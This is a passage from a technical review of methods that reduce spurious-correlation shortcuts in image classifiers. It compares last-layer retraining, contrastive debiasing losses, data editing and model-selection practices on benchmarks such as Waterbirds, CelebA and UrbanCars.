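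Waterbirds is a poor dataset for judging encoders. Izmailov and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fitted a last layer to balanced validation images, without training the encoder on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they first fine-tuned the encoder on the Waterbirds training set. Correct-N-Contrast's published 88.5% is therefore no evidence that it learned better features for recognizing birds. On CelebA, a larger pretrained network whose encoder was not trained on the faces reached 88.3%, while the best fine-tuned one reached 92.2%.

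Random image changes don't seem to explain much on photographs either. After last-layer retraining, networks trained without them were competitive on every image dataset except chest X-rays. Some changes did harm, such as blending pairs of satellite images, which reduced worst-group accuracy from 42% to 30%.

In some cases, however, the encoder is the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on images whose shape and texture conflict, and it classified 21.4% of them by shape. Fitting a new last layer to images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

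They also built images with a handwritten digit above a car or truck. A new last layer could identify the vehicle accurately when the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, but not when it always agreed. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard useful attributes before its last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy by fitting the classifier to features selected from all layers. A loss that reshapes the representation can help most in cases like these.

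### What remains when the sampling is fixed

Last-layer retraining also depends on balanced data, although *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reported gains even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority samples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the training set and the held-out set. They kept the amount of data constant and let the ERM baseline also train on the held-out samples.

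Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the results of retraining and ERM at the same ratio had correlations above 0.9.

Some versions of last-layer retraining need no group labels because they balance the groups indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) gives each held-out sample a weight proportional to

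$$\beta_{y}\, e^{-\gamma p_y},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct class, $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out samples in that class, and $\gamma$ is a constant. Suppose 95% of the cows are on grass, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for a cow on grass and 0.05 for a cow on sand. With $\gamma \approx 3.3$, each cow on sand counts 19 times as much as a cow on grass, so the two groups have equal total weight. This is the same kind of guess about bias-conflicting samples that contrastive methods use to choose their pairs.

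Contrastive methods therefore have to outperform methods that use the same samples or guesses, and in several earlier experiments they did. DCWP's alignment loss added three to six points over the same weighted cross-entropy alone. On Waterbirds, Correct-N-Contrast beat PGI by nine points with the same kind of batches, and the contrastive loss added 18 points to a CLIP adapter that already used rebalanced cross-entropy.

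The gain was smaller on CelebA, where the contrastive adapter was less than a point ahead of DFR with guessed groups. The contrastive term thus adds something beyond the sampling, but how much depends heavily on the dataset and on how good the competing method is.

### Oversampling and representation-level methods in medical images

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) tests oversampling, several methods that change the representation, and combinations of the two. None of the methods is contrastive, but the design still tests what a representation-level term adds to balanced data.

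In the three tasks, the bias attribute was line thickness for sorting handwritten digits into two classes, the patient's sex for detecting fluid around the lungs in X-rays, and an artificial image filter for detecting deposits called drusen in retinal scans. In training, 95% of the images had the bias attribute usual for their class. In the hardest test, 95% had the opposite attribute.

The encoder produces four numbers per image, two for the class and two for the bias attribute. One method penalizes the pairs' distance correlation, a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only if they are independent. Another, MINE, reduces the mutual information between the pairs, which it estimates with an extra network. The adversarial method instead trains a single representation from which a second classifier can't predict the bias attribute.

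The scores are AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. The last column gives a simple classifier's accuracy at predicting the bias attribute from the numbers meant for the class, in the order digits, X-rays, retinal scans. Chance is 50% for both measures.

| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans | Bias attribute predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
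| ERM | 88% | 46% | 74% | 80 / 85 / 84 |
| Oversampling | 97% | 84% | 90% | 84 / 67 / 80 |
| Adversarial training | 96% | 64% | 93% | 59 / 69 / 76 |
| Distance correlation | 92% | 49% | 88% | 64 / 76 / 77 |
| Distance correlation and oversampling | 98% | 85% | 98% | 52 / 54 / 55 |
| MINE | 98% | 85% | 97% | 48 / 52 / 53 |

Oversampling alone produced nearly all the improvement on the digits and X-rays, where adding the distance correlation gained only one point. Adding it gained eight points on the retinal scans, although the oversampling results varied by nine points between runs. MINE matched the best combination without oversampling, but took 501 minutes on the digits, compared with one minute for oversampling.

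The last column shows a difference that is mostly not visible in the scores. After oversampling, the representations still contained a lot of information about the bias attribute, but the last layer relied on it less. That is enough if the last layer stays unchanged, but the shortcut could return if someone later fits a new one to biased data.

### Bias-sharing pairs in frozen CLIP features

Mertia and colleagues compared debiasing methods that leave CLIP's encoder frozen. On UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, most of the methods did worse than no debiasing. The next table gives the lowest accuracy among the groups that contradict both shortcuts, using two types of classifier. One picks the class whose text description is closest to the image, and the other is a trained linear classifier.

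| Method | Closest text description | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.0% | 38.7% |
| RoboShot | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| PRISM | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| PRISM-mini | 6.5% | 11.3% |
| FairerCLIP | 58.1% | 8.1% |
| SEM | 61.3% | 38.7% |
| Mertia and colleagues' method | 81.2% | 81.2% |

The negative result holds only for the linear classifier. With text descriptions, no method did worse than the baseline, and FairerCLIP and SEM did far better. (SEM changes only the text vectors, so it has no effect on the linear classifier.)

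Like RoboShot, PRISM uses a language model to identify attributes that might be misleading. Giving PRISM the true shortcuts raised its accuracy with the linear classifier from 3.2% to 17.7%, still well below the baseline. PRISM's method of removing attributes from the features therefore seems to lower accuracy even when the attributes are correct.

Mertia and colleagues instead look for bias-sharing pairs, two images from different classes with the same bias attribute, such as a cow on grass and a camel on grass. If the usual attribute differs between the classes, one image in the pair must be bias-aligned and the other bias-conflicting. Correct-N-Contrast looks for the same pairs when choosing negatives, but it needs an ERM model's predictions to find them.

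In this case, CLIP's own similarities are enough to find pairs that share a shortcut. Of the 16 million pairs of training images from different classes, 18.1% share at least one shortcut. Mertia and colleagues kept only the 986 most similar pairs, and 94.8% of those share at least one.

They then learn a matrix that transforms the frozen features. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity after the transformation, $\mathcal{P}$ the set of very similar pairs from different classes and $\mathcal{Q}$ a set of dissimilar pairs from the same class, the loss is

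$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} \max(0,\, s_{ij} - m_{\text{push}}) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{Q}} \max(0,\, m_{\text{pull}} - s_{ij}).$$

Each pair stops contributing to the loss once its similarity reaches the margin, $m_{\text{push}}$ or $m_{\text{pull}}$. In single runs, accuracy was 83.9% with both terms, 48.4% with only the first and 6.5% with only the second.

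Like a contrastive loss, this loss pulls some pairs together and pushes others apart, but the study doesn't test any version of SupCon. It also doesn't test a simple method that gives bias-conflicting cars more weight in the linear classifier, so it can't show whether using pairs works better than reweighting. The choice of encoder mattered about as much as the debiasing. With features from DINOv3, a newer encoder trained without captions, the ordinary linear classifier reached 80.7%, and the learned matrix raised this to 83.9%.

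### Group labels in model selection

A method that trains without group labels can still depend on them for model selection. Suppose a search over settings produces the two invented classifiers from the first section, one that uses only the background and one that recognizes the animal equally well in every group. On validation data with the same bias as the training data, the first has higher average accuracy and the second has higher worst-group accuracy. A researcher who selects by worst-group accuracy will keep the second, but needs group labels to compute that metric.

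This kind of selection can greatly improve even ERM. On CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues chose both the settings and the epoch by worst-group validation accuracy, and their ERM network reached 79.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues reported 46.9% for ERM with the same type of network. Idrissi and colleagues also measured how much accuracy each method loses when they select by average accuracy instead. The figures are mean worst-group accuracies over their four datasets.

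| Method | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class balancing | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Without group labels for selection, Just Train Twice fell below ERM. Group subsampling lost the least and came out ahead of Group DRO.

Model selection matters less for some methods that use bias labels in training. Müller and Berens chose each run's model by validation loss, and oversampling still raised the score on X-rays from 46% to 84%.

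Correct-N-Contrast also relies on validation group labels, but Idrissi and colleagues did not test any contrastive methods, so its drop could be smaller or larger than these figures.

Published tables often obscure this use of labels. Correct-N-Contrast uses group labels for validation, as Kirichenko and colleagues list, but Li and colleagues list it as needing none. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, describe their method, D2CP, as working without group labels, but they report the network version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which can't be computed without those labels.

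In the D2CP paper's table, D2CP leads Correct-N-Contrast by 2.3 points on Waterbirds and 3.0 on CelebA. The Correct-N-Contrast figures are copied from that method's original paper, and D2CP used a different type of pretrained network, so the lead could come from the network instead of the debiasing method.

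## When does the objective fail?

A debiasing contrastive loss needs positives that have the anchor's class but a different bias attribute. The chosen positives may not meet this condition if the guessed bias attributes or the class labels are wrong, or if the training data contain no such samples. Even with well-chosen pairs, training can leave a second shortcut in place or remove information that a later task needs.

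### Wrong guesses about the bias attribute

Suppose the anchor is a cow on grass, and the bias-capturing model wrongly marks some other cows on grass as bias-conflicting. These become positives. They are still cows, but they don't counteract the background. With the animal and background coordinates from the earlier examples, correct positives are at (1, −1) and wrong ones at (1, 1). If a share $w$ of the positives is wrong, their mean is

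$$(1,\; 2w - 1).$$

The background coordinate is −1 if every guess is correct and 0 if half are wrong. If 95% are wrong, it is 0.9, the same as for plain SupCon when 95% of the cows are on grass.

Zhang and colleagues measured how wrong guesses about colour affect worst-group accuracy on their five-class Colored MNIST. They took the true colour labels and replaced a share of them at random. Only 0.5% of the digits are bias-conflicting, so even a small error rate among the rest can wrongly mark more digits as bias-conflicting than there really are. The second column below estimates how many of the digits marked as bias-conflicting really were, assuming that the replacements were spread evenly over the five colours. The other two columns give worst-group accuracy.

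| Labels replaced | Marked digits that really conflict | Correct-N-Contrast | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 80.6% | 78.4% |
| 1% | 39% | 76.5% | 70.2% |
| 10% | 6% | 61.3% | 53.8% |
| 25% | 2% | 53.2% | 43.6% |

Correct-N-Contrast lost 27 points and Just Train Twice lost 35. At the highest noise level, both methods' results varied by about seven points between runs, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. Both still did far better than ERM, which scored 0%. Even 2% is more than four times the share of bias-conflicting digits in the training data. Random errors may do less harm than a real model's errors, which can recur on the same kind of image.

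Park and colleagues compared two bias-capturing models for DCWP on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting images. Their usual model had a mining precision of 86%. When they replaced it with an early-stopped ERM network, whose precision was 20%, unbiased accuracy fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Accuracy fell by six points on conflicting images and rose by almost three on aligned images, as one would expect if the DCWP network relied more on the shortcut.

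Oversampling may explain why performance fell by only about five points despite such a large drop in precision. If marked images appear 80 times as often as the others, as they do when DCWP prunes with its standard settings, truly conflicting images make up about 36% of the draws with the precise model and 15% with the imprecise one, both far above the original 1%.

### Mislabelled samples

Suppose a photograph of a cow on grass is mislabelled "camel". A network that has learned only backgrounds predicts "cow" for this photograph and for one of a real camel on grass, so it gets both wrong. Once the network has also learned the animals, it classifies the real camel correctly but still predicts "cow" for the mislabelled photograph. The mislabelled photograph therefore keeps a high loss for longer, and looks even more like a bias-conflicting sample than the real camel does.

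Mislabelled samples can outnumber bias-conflicting ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs are bias-conflicting, and 2% of both the bias-conflicting and the typical photographs are mislabelled. A classifier that uses only the background then misclassifies 49 correctly labelled bias-conflicting photographs and 19 mislabelled typical ones, so 28% of its errors are on mislabelled photographs. If only five photographs are bias-conflicting, about 20 of its 25 errors are on mislabelled ones.

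These errors do a different kind of harm from wrong guesses about the background. If the anchor is a typical camel on sand, at (−1, −1), a real camel on grass is at (−1, 1) and the mislabelled cow is at (1, 1). If a share $m$ of the positives is mislabelled, their mean is

$$(2m - 1,\; 1).$$

The background coordinate still counters the shortcut, but the signal for the animal weakens as $m$ grows and disappears at $m = 1/2$. Above that, the loss pulls camels toward cows. Oversampling repeats the mislabelled photographs as often as the real conflicting ones, so a model trained with cross-entropy learns the wrong labels too.

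There is little experimental evidence on how wrong class labels affect the objective. The noise test on Colored MNIST changed the guessed colours but left the class labels intact. Mislabelled images do get confused with bias-conflicting ones in practice, since Sebra's ranking puts both at the same end. CHORD's test might filter out some of the mislabelled images, because a cow mislabelled as a camel shouldn't move closer to the camels when the background has less influence. The marked images can also be checked by hand when there are few of them. In the Corrupted CIFAR-10 experiment, the more precise model marked only about 440 of 50,000 images.

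### Bias that is no easier to learn than the class

Mining by errors assumes that a network learns the bias attribute first. If it learns the animals first, its early errors are photographs in which the animal is hard to recognize. Suppose a briefly trained network correctly identifies 94% of the animals on each background. It would misclassify 60 of the 1,000 photographs, but only three of these would be bias-conflicting.

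The other 57 show animals that are hard to make out on their usual background. The background is the most useful cue in these photographs, so giving these images more weight teaches the network to use it. This is one way mining could strengthen a shortcut, as Hwang and colleagues warn.

The problem is probably worst when the class and the bias attribute are about equally easy to learn. If the attribute is much harder, the network may hardly use it, as when Nam and colleagues trained a network to classify digits by colour. Learning from Failure's poor results on UTKFace could be due to the class and the attribute being about equally easy to learn, but other causes are possible.

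If the first model does about equally well on every group, its errors provide little information about the bias attribute. A small set of images with bias labels can reveal this problem.

### No bias-conflicting samples

If every cow in the training data is on grass, BiasCon has no positives for a cow. Neither does DCWP's spread term, whose formula would divide by zero. Correct-N-Contrast can still find cows that its first model misclassifies, but they are just unusual cows on grass. SoftCon always has positives, but if all the cows have similar backgrounds, it becomes almost the same as SupCon.

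*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of a training set with only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The same images and labels could equally well belong to a task of classifying backgrounds, so any debiasing method, whatever its loss, needs other information to determine which task is meant.

Their method, SupER, gets this information from the superclass, a broader category that contains all the classes, such as "bird". It works as follows:

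1. CLIP receives the phrase for the superclass and produces a map of the image regions that match it.
2. An encoder divides its features into two sets, each with its own classifier.
3. A loss makes the regions that affect the first classifier match CLIP's map, and those that affect the second match the rest of the image.
4. At test time, SupER uses only the first classifier.

The word "bird" is the same for both classes, so CLIP provides no information about whether a bird is a waterbird. This limits how much of CLIP's bias SupER inherits. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the standard Waterbirds data and on a version with both minority groups removed from the training set.

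| Method | 95% bias-aligned | 100% bias-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 86.5% | 62.1% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| DFR | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| ERM on birds without backgrounds | 85.6% | 83.0% |

Correct-N-Contrast lost 24 points when the minority groups were missing, while SupER lost five and came close to a network that was never shown the backgrounds. With the minority groups present, SupER was slightly worse than Correct-N-Contrast. Results were similar on MetaShift, a collection of photographs whose test groups are absent from training. Correct-N-Contrast led SupER by 81.1% to 79.8% when the training and test groups differed least, but when they differed most, SupER reached 71.4% and Correct-N-Contrast fell to 49.6%, below ERM's 52.6%.

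SupER depends on a well-chosen phrase. On a dataset of dog breeds, replacing "dog" with "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 4.8 points. It also separates features mainly by their location in the image, so it should help less when the bias attribute is part of the object, such as the colour of a digit or the gender of a face.

### Creating the missing samples

*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes bias-conflicting samples by editing the training images. A vision-language model first lists keywords for each image. For each class, BiasEdit removes the keywords that name the class itself. From the remaining keywords that make the class more likely, it chooses the one with the highest mutual information with the class as the bias attribute. An image editor then changes either the bias attribute or the class. For example, if most young people in the data are women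 and most old people are men, it can turn a photograph of a young woman into one of a young man or an old woman, both of which are bias-conflicting.

A network trains on the original and edited images with ordinary cross-entropy. The next table gives accuracy on bias-conflicting and then bias-aligned test images, after training on data with no bias-conflicting samples. In Dogs & Cats, the bias attribute is fur colour.

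| Method | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.6 / 100.0 | 38.0 / 99.3 | 20.0 / 97.3 | 21.7 / 95.1 |
| SoftCon | 0.1 / 100.0 | 39.4 / 99.3 | 23.6 / 97.8 | 25.7 / 95.0 |
| BiasEdit | 91.3 / 96.6 | 62.5 / 98.9 | 59.0 / 96.9 | 58.3 / 91.5 |

SoftCon did barely better than ordinary training, which would make sense if its loss had become almost the same as SupCon. BiasEdit did much better on all four datasets, although it still misclassified about 40% of the conflicting photographs. Extra data explain little of the gain. When Seo and colleagues reduced the edited dataset to its original size, the mean of the two accuracies fell by less than one point on BFFHQ and Waterbirds, by 1.3 points on Colored MNIST and by 4.9 points on Dogs & Cats.

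Generating new images from text descriptions worked less well than editing. On BFFHQ, generation reduced mean accuracy from 68.6% to 62.0%, whereas editing raised it to 80.7%. Generated images often differed from the originals in pose or camera angle, which the descriptions did not capture.

BiasEdit counts keywords instead of collecting a network's errors, so it doesn't assume that the bias is easy to learn. On BFFHQ, it identified "woman" and "man" as the bias whether 0%, 1% or 5% of the images were bias-conflicting. An older method that examines errors proposed words such as "glasses" when there were no conflicting images. But a keyword that predicts the class can also describe a legitimate feature, so BiasEdit would edit out the camels' humps if "hump" had the highest mutual information with the camel class.

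### Several shortcuts at once

In UrbanCars, the background and the object beside the car each independently match the class 95% of the time. Suppose BiasCon has labels only for the background, and the anchor is an urban car with an urban background and an urban object. If half of the 8,000 training images show urban cars, BiasCon would treat them as follows:

| Background | Object | Expected number | Role in BiasCon |
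|---|---|---|---|
| urban | urban | 3,610 | negative |
| country | urban | 190 | positive |
| urban | country | 190 | negative |
| country | country | 10 | positive |

Of the 200 positives, 190 have a different background but the same type of object. If the coordinates represent the car, the background and the object, in that order, the mean of the positives is (1, −1, 0.9), compared with (1, 0.9, 0.9) for SupCon. BiasCon therefore reverses the pull toward the background but leaves the pull toward the object as strong as before. It also pushes away the 190 cars with the same background but a different type of object, which could train the network not to rely on the object.

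Bias labels for both attributes would help, because the positives could then be all the urban cars that differ from the anchor in at least one attribute. Their mean would be about (1, −0.03, −0.03), so neither shortcut would get a useful signal. Requiring a difference in both attributes would leave only ten positives.

In experiments on UrbanCars and ImageNet, *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* found that reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. To avoid this, it proposes a method called Last Layer Ensemble. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear model in which each feature adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the correct class. If a feature agrees with the label with probability $\rho$, its contribution has size

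$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Suppose the car's visible features agree with the label 90% of the time and each shortcut agrees with it 95% of the time. The car's features then contribute 2.2 to the total evidence, and each shortcut contributes 2.9. The table shows the total evidence for cars whose own features are typical of their class. The classifier is right if the total is positive.

| Group | Both shortcuts in use | Background removed |
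|---|---|---|
| both shortcuts match the class | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| only the background is misleading | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| only the object is misleading | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| both are misleading | −3.7 | −0.7 |

Removing the background makes the classifier get the third group wrong, where before it was right, because the background had been compensating for the misleading object. The worst group, in which both shortcuts mislead, doesn't get worse, and Alavi proves that it never does in the linear model. He also proves that the classifier gets every group right once the car's contribution exceeds the combined contribution of the remaining shortcuts. A rise in errors on one group therefore doesn't prove that debiasing has made the classifier less robust overall.

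In the same model, repairing data with edits carries a risk. Suppose an image editor that should change only the background also turns an urban car into a country car, and the image keeps the label "urban". If the object beside the car is urban, a classifier that ignores the background and fits this image must misclassify real country cars beside urban objects. In a simulation where the remaining shortcuts always matched the label, one such edit among 1,000 samples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps.

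This extreme result requires data with no counterexamples to the remaining shortcuts. If the data contain some counterexamples, the share of bad edits must stay below a limit. If the car's features agree with the label 99% of the time and one shortcut that agrees with it 95% of the time remains, the limit is about 4%. If no shortcut remains, the limit is 50%. Regularization makes the classifier more tolerant of bad edits. Alavi recommends checking a random sample of the edits by hand.

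Selecting pairs by similarity can address several shortcuts without specifying them. On UrbanCars, where the shortcuts are the background and an object, Mertia and colleagues selected very similar pairs from different classes. Of these pairs, 47.6% shared both shortcuts, 35.2% shared only the background and 12.1% shared only the object. With a linear classifier, their method's lowest accuracy was 85.2% for groups with an unusual background, 83.6% for groups with an unusual object and 81.2% when both were unusual, so it did not simply replace reliance on one shortcut with reliance on the other.

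Overlap between the two shortcuts may explain why removing named attributes from CLIP's features worked so poorly. Their text directions have a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one attribute can leave a remainder that the classifier then uses.

SoftCon helped little on a version of CelebA in which both gender and age correlate with smiling. Seo and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 46.9% for ordinary training, 51.8% for SoftCon and 63.4% for BiasEdit.

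### Loss of detail within a class

An encoder that maps all cows to one point can be used to tell cows from camels, but not to tell breeds of cow apart. Chen and colleagues (2022) address this problem in *Perfectly Balanced*. Subclasses can become indistinguishable late in training, as in the experiment by Xue and colleagues with broad and narrow classes.

Debiasing losses can erase differences between subclasses, especially when those subclasses correlate with the bias attribute. If one breed of cow lives mainly on sand, pulling cows on sand toward cows on grass also pulls that breed toward the others, because the loss cannot distinguish differences in the ground from differences in the animal. The same could happen when the bias label is a hospital, as in the COVID-19 experiment with EnD. If one hospital treated more severe cases, making its scans resemble those from the other hospital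 could remove signs of severity.

Losses that push bias-aligned samples apart, such as BiasCon and DCWP's spread term, keep some variation within a class, but that variation may not correspond to breeds. Adding a loss on two views of the same image, as ConTeX does, encourages the network to preserve differences between individual images. Retraining only the last layer avoids the problem because it leaves the encoder unchanged and available for other tasks.

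### Tests that miss a remaining shortcut

A classifier can also learn from the absence of a cue. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. A network can use the patch to raise the score for "benign", but also to lower the score for "malignant". In the second case, a missing patch counts as evidence of cancer.

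A common remedy penalizes the network when the patch contributes to the "benign" score. Hesse and colleagues added the same penalty for the "malignant" score, then tested the networks on images without patches and on images with the bias reversed, where only malignant lesions had patches. The first two columns of results give the mean of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Training | No patches | Reversed bias | Malignant lesions with a patch |
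|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 51% | 2% | 0% |
| Penalty for "benign" only | 77% | 41% | 17% |
| Penalty for both | 81% | 59% | 43% |

A network trained on images without patches also reached 81% on the first test. Compared with that network, the usual penalty seemed to have removed most of the shortcut, but the network trained with this penalty still misclassified 83% of malignant lesions with a patch. Penalizing both scores helped, but the network still misclassified more than half of these lesions.

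Neither penalty is a contrastive loss. In principle, BiasCon would treat the presence and absence of a cue alike by pulling together benign lesions with and without a patch, but it couldn't do so here because every benign training image had a patch. The result matters for testing any debiased classifier, because malignant lesions with patches appear in an unbiased test set with every combination of class and attribute, but not in a test that only removes the cue.

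Reporting accuracy only on bias-conflicting samples can hide poor accuracy on bias-aligned ones. Seo and colleagues trained SelecMix on Waterbirds without any conflicting samples and chose the version that did best on conflicting test images. That version classified 83.7% of the conflicting images correctly but only 27.9% of the aligned ones. A classifier that always predicted the bird type that doesn't match the background would get 100% on conflicting images and 0% on aligned ones, so a high score on conflicting samples alone doesn't show that a network recognizes birds.

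Even a test with every known combination covers only the attributes someone thought to label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that such tests can confirm that a model avoids particular shortcuts, but not that it uses meaningful features.
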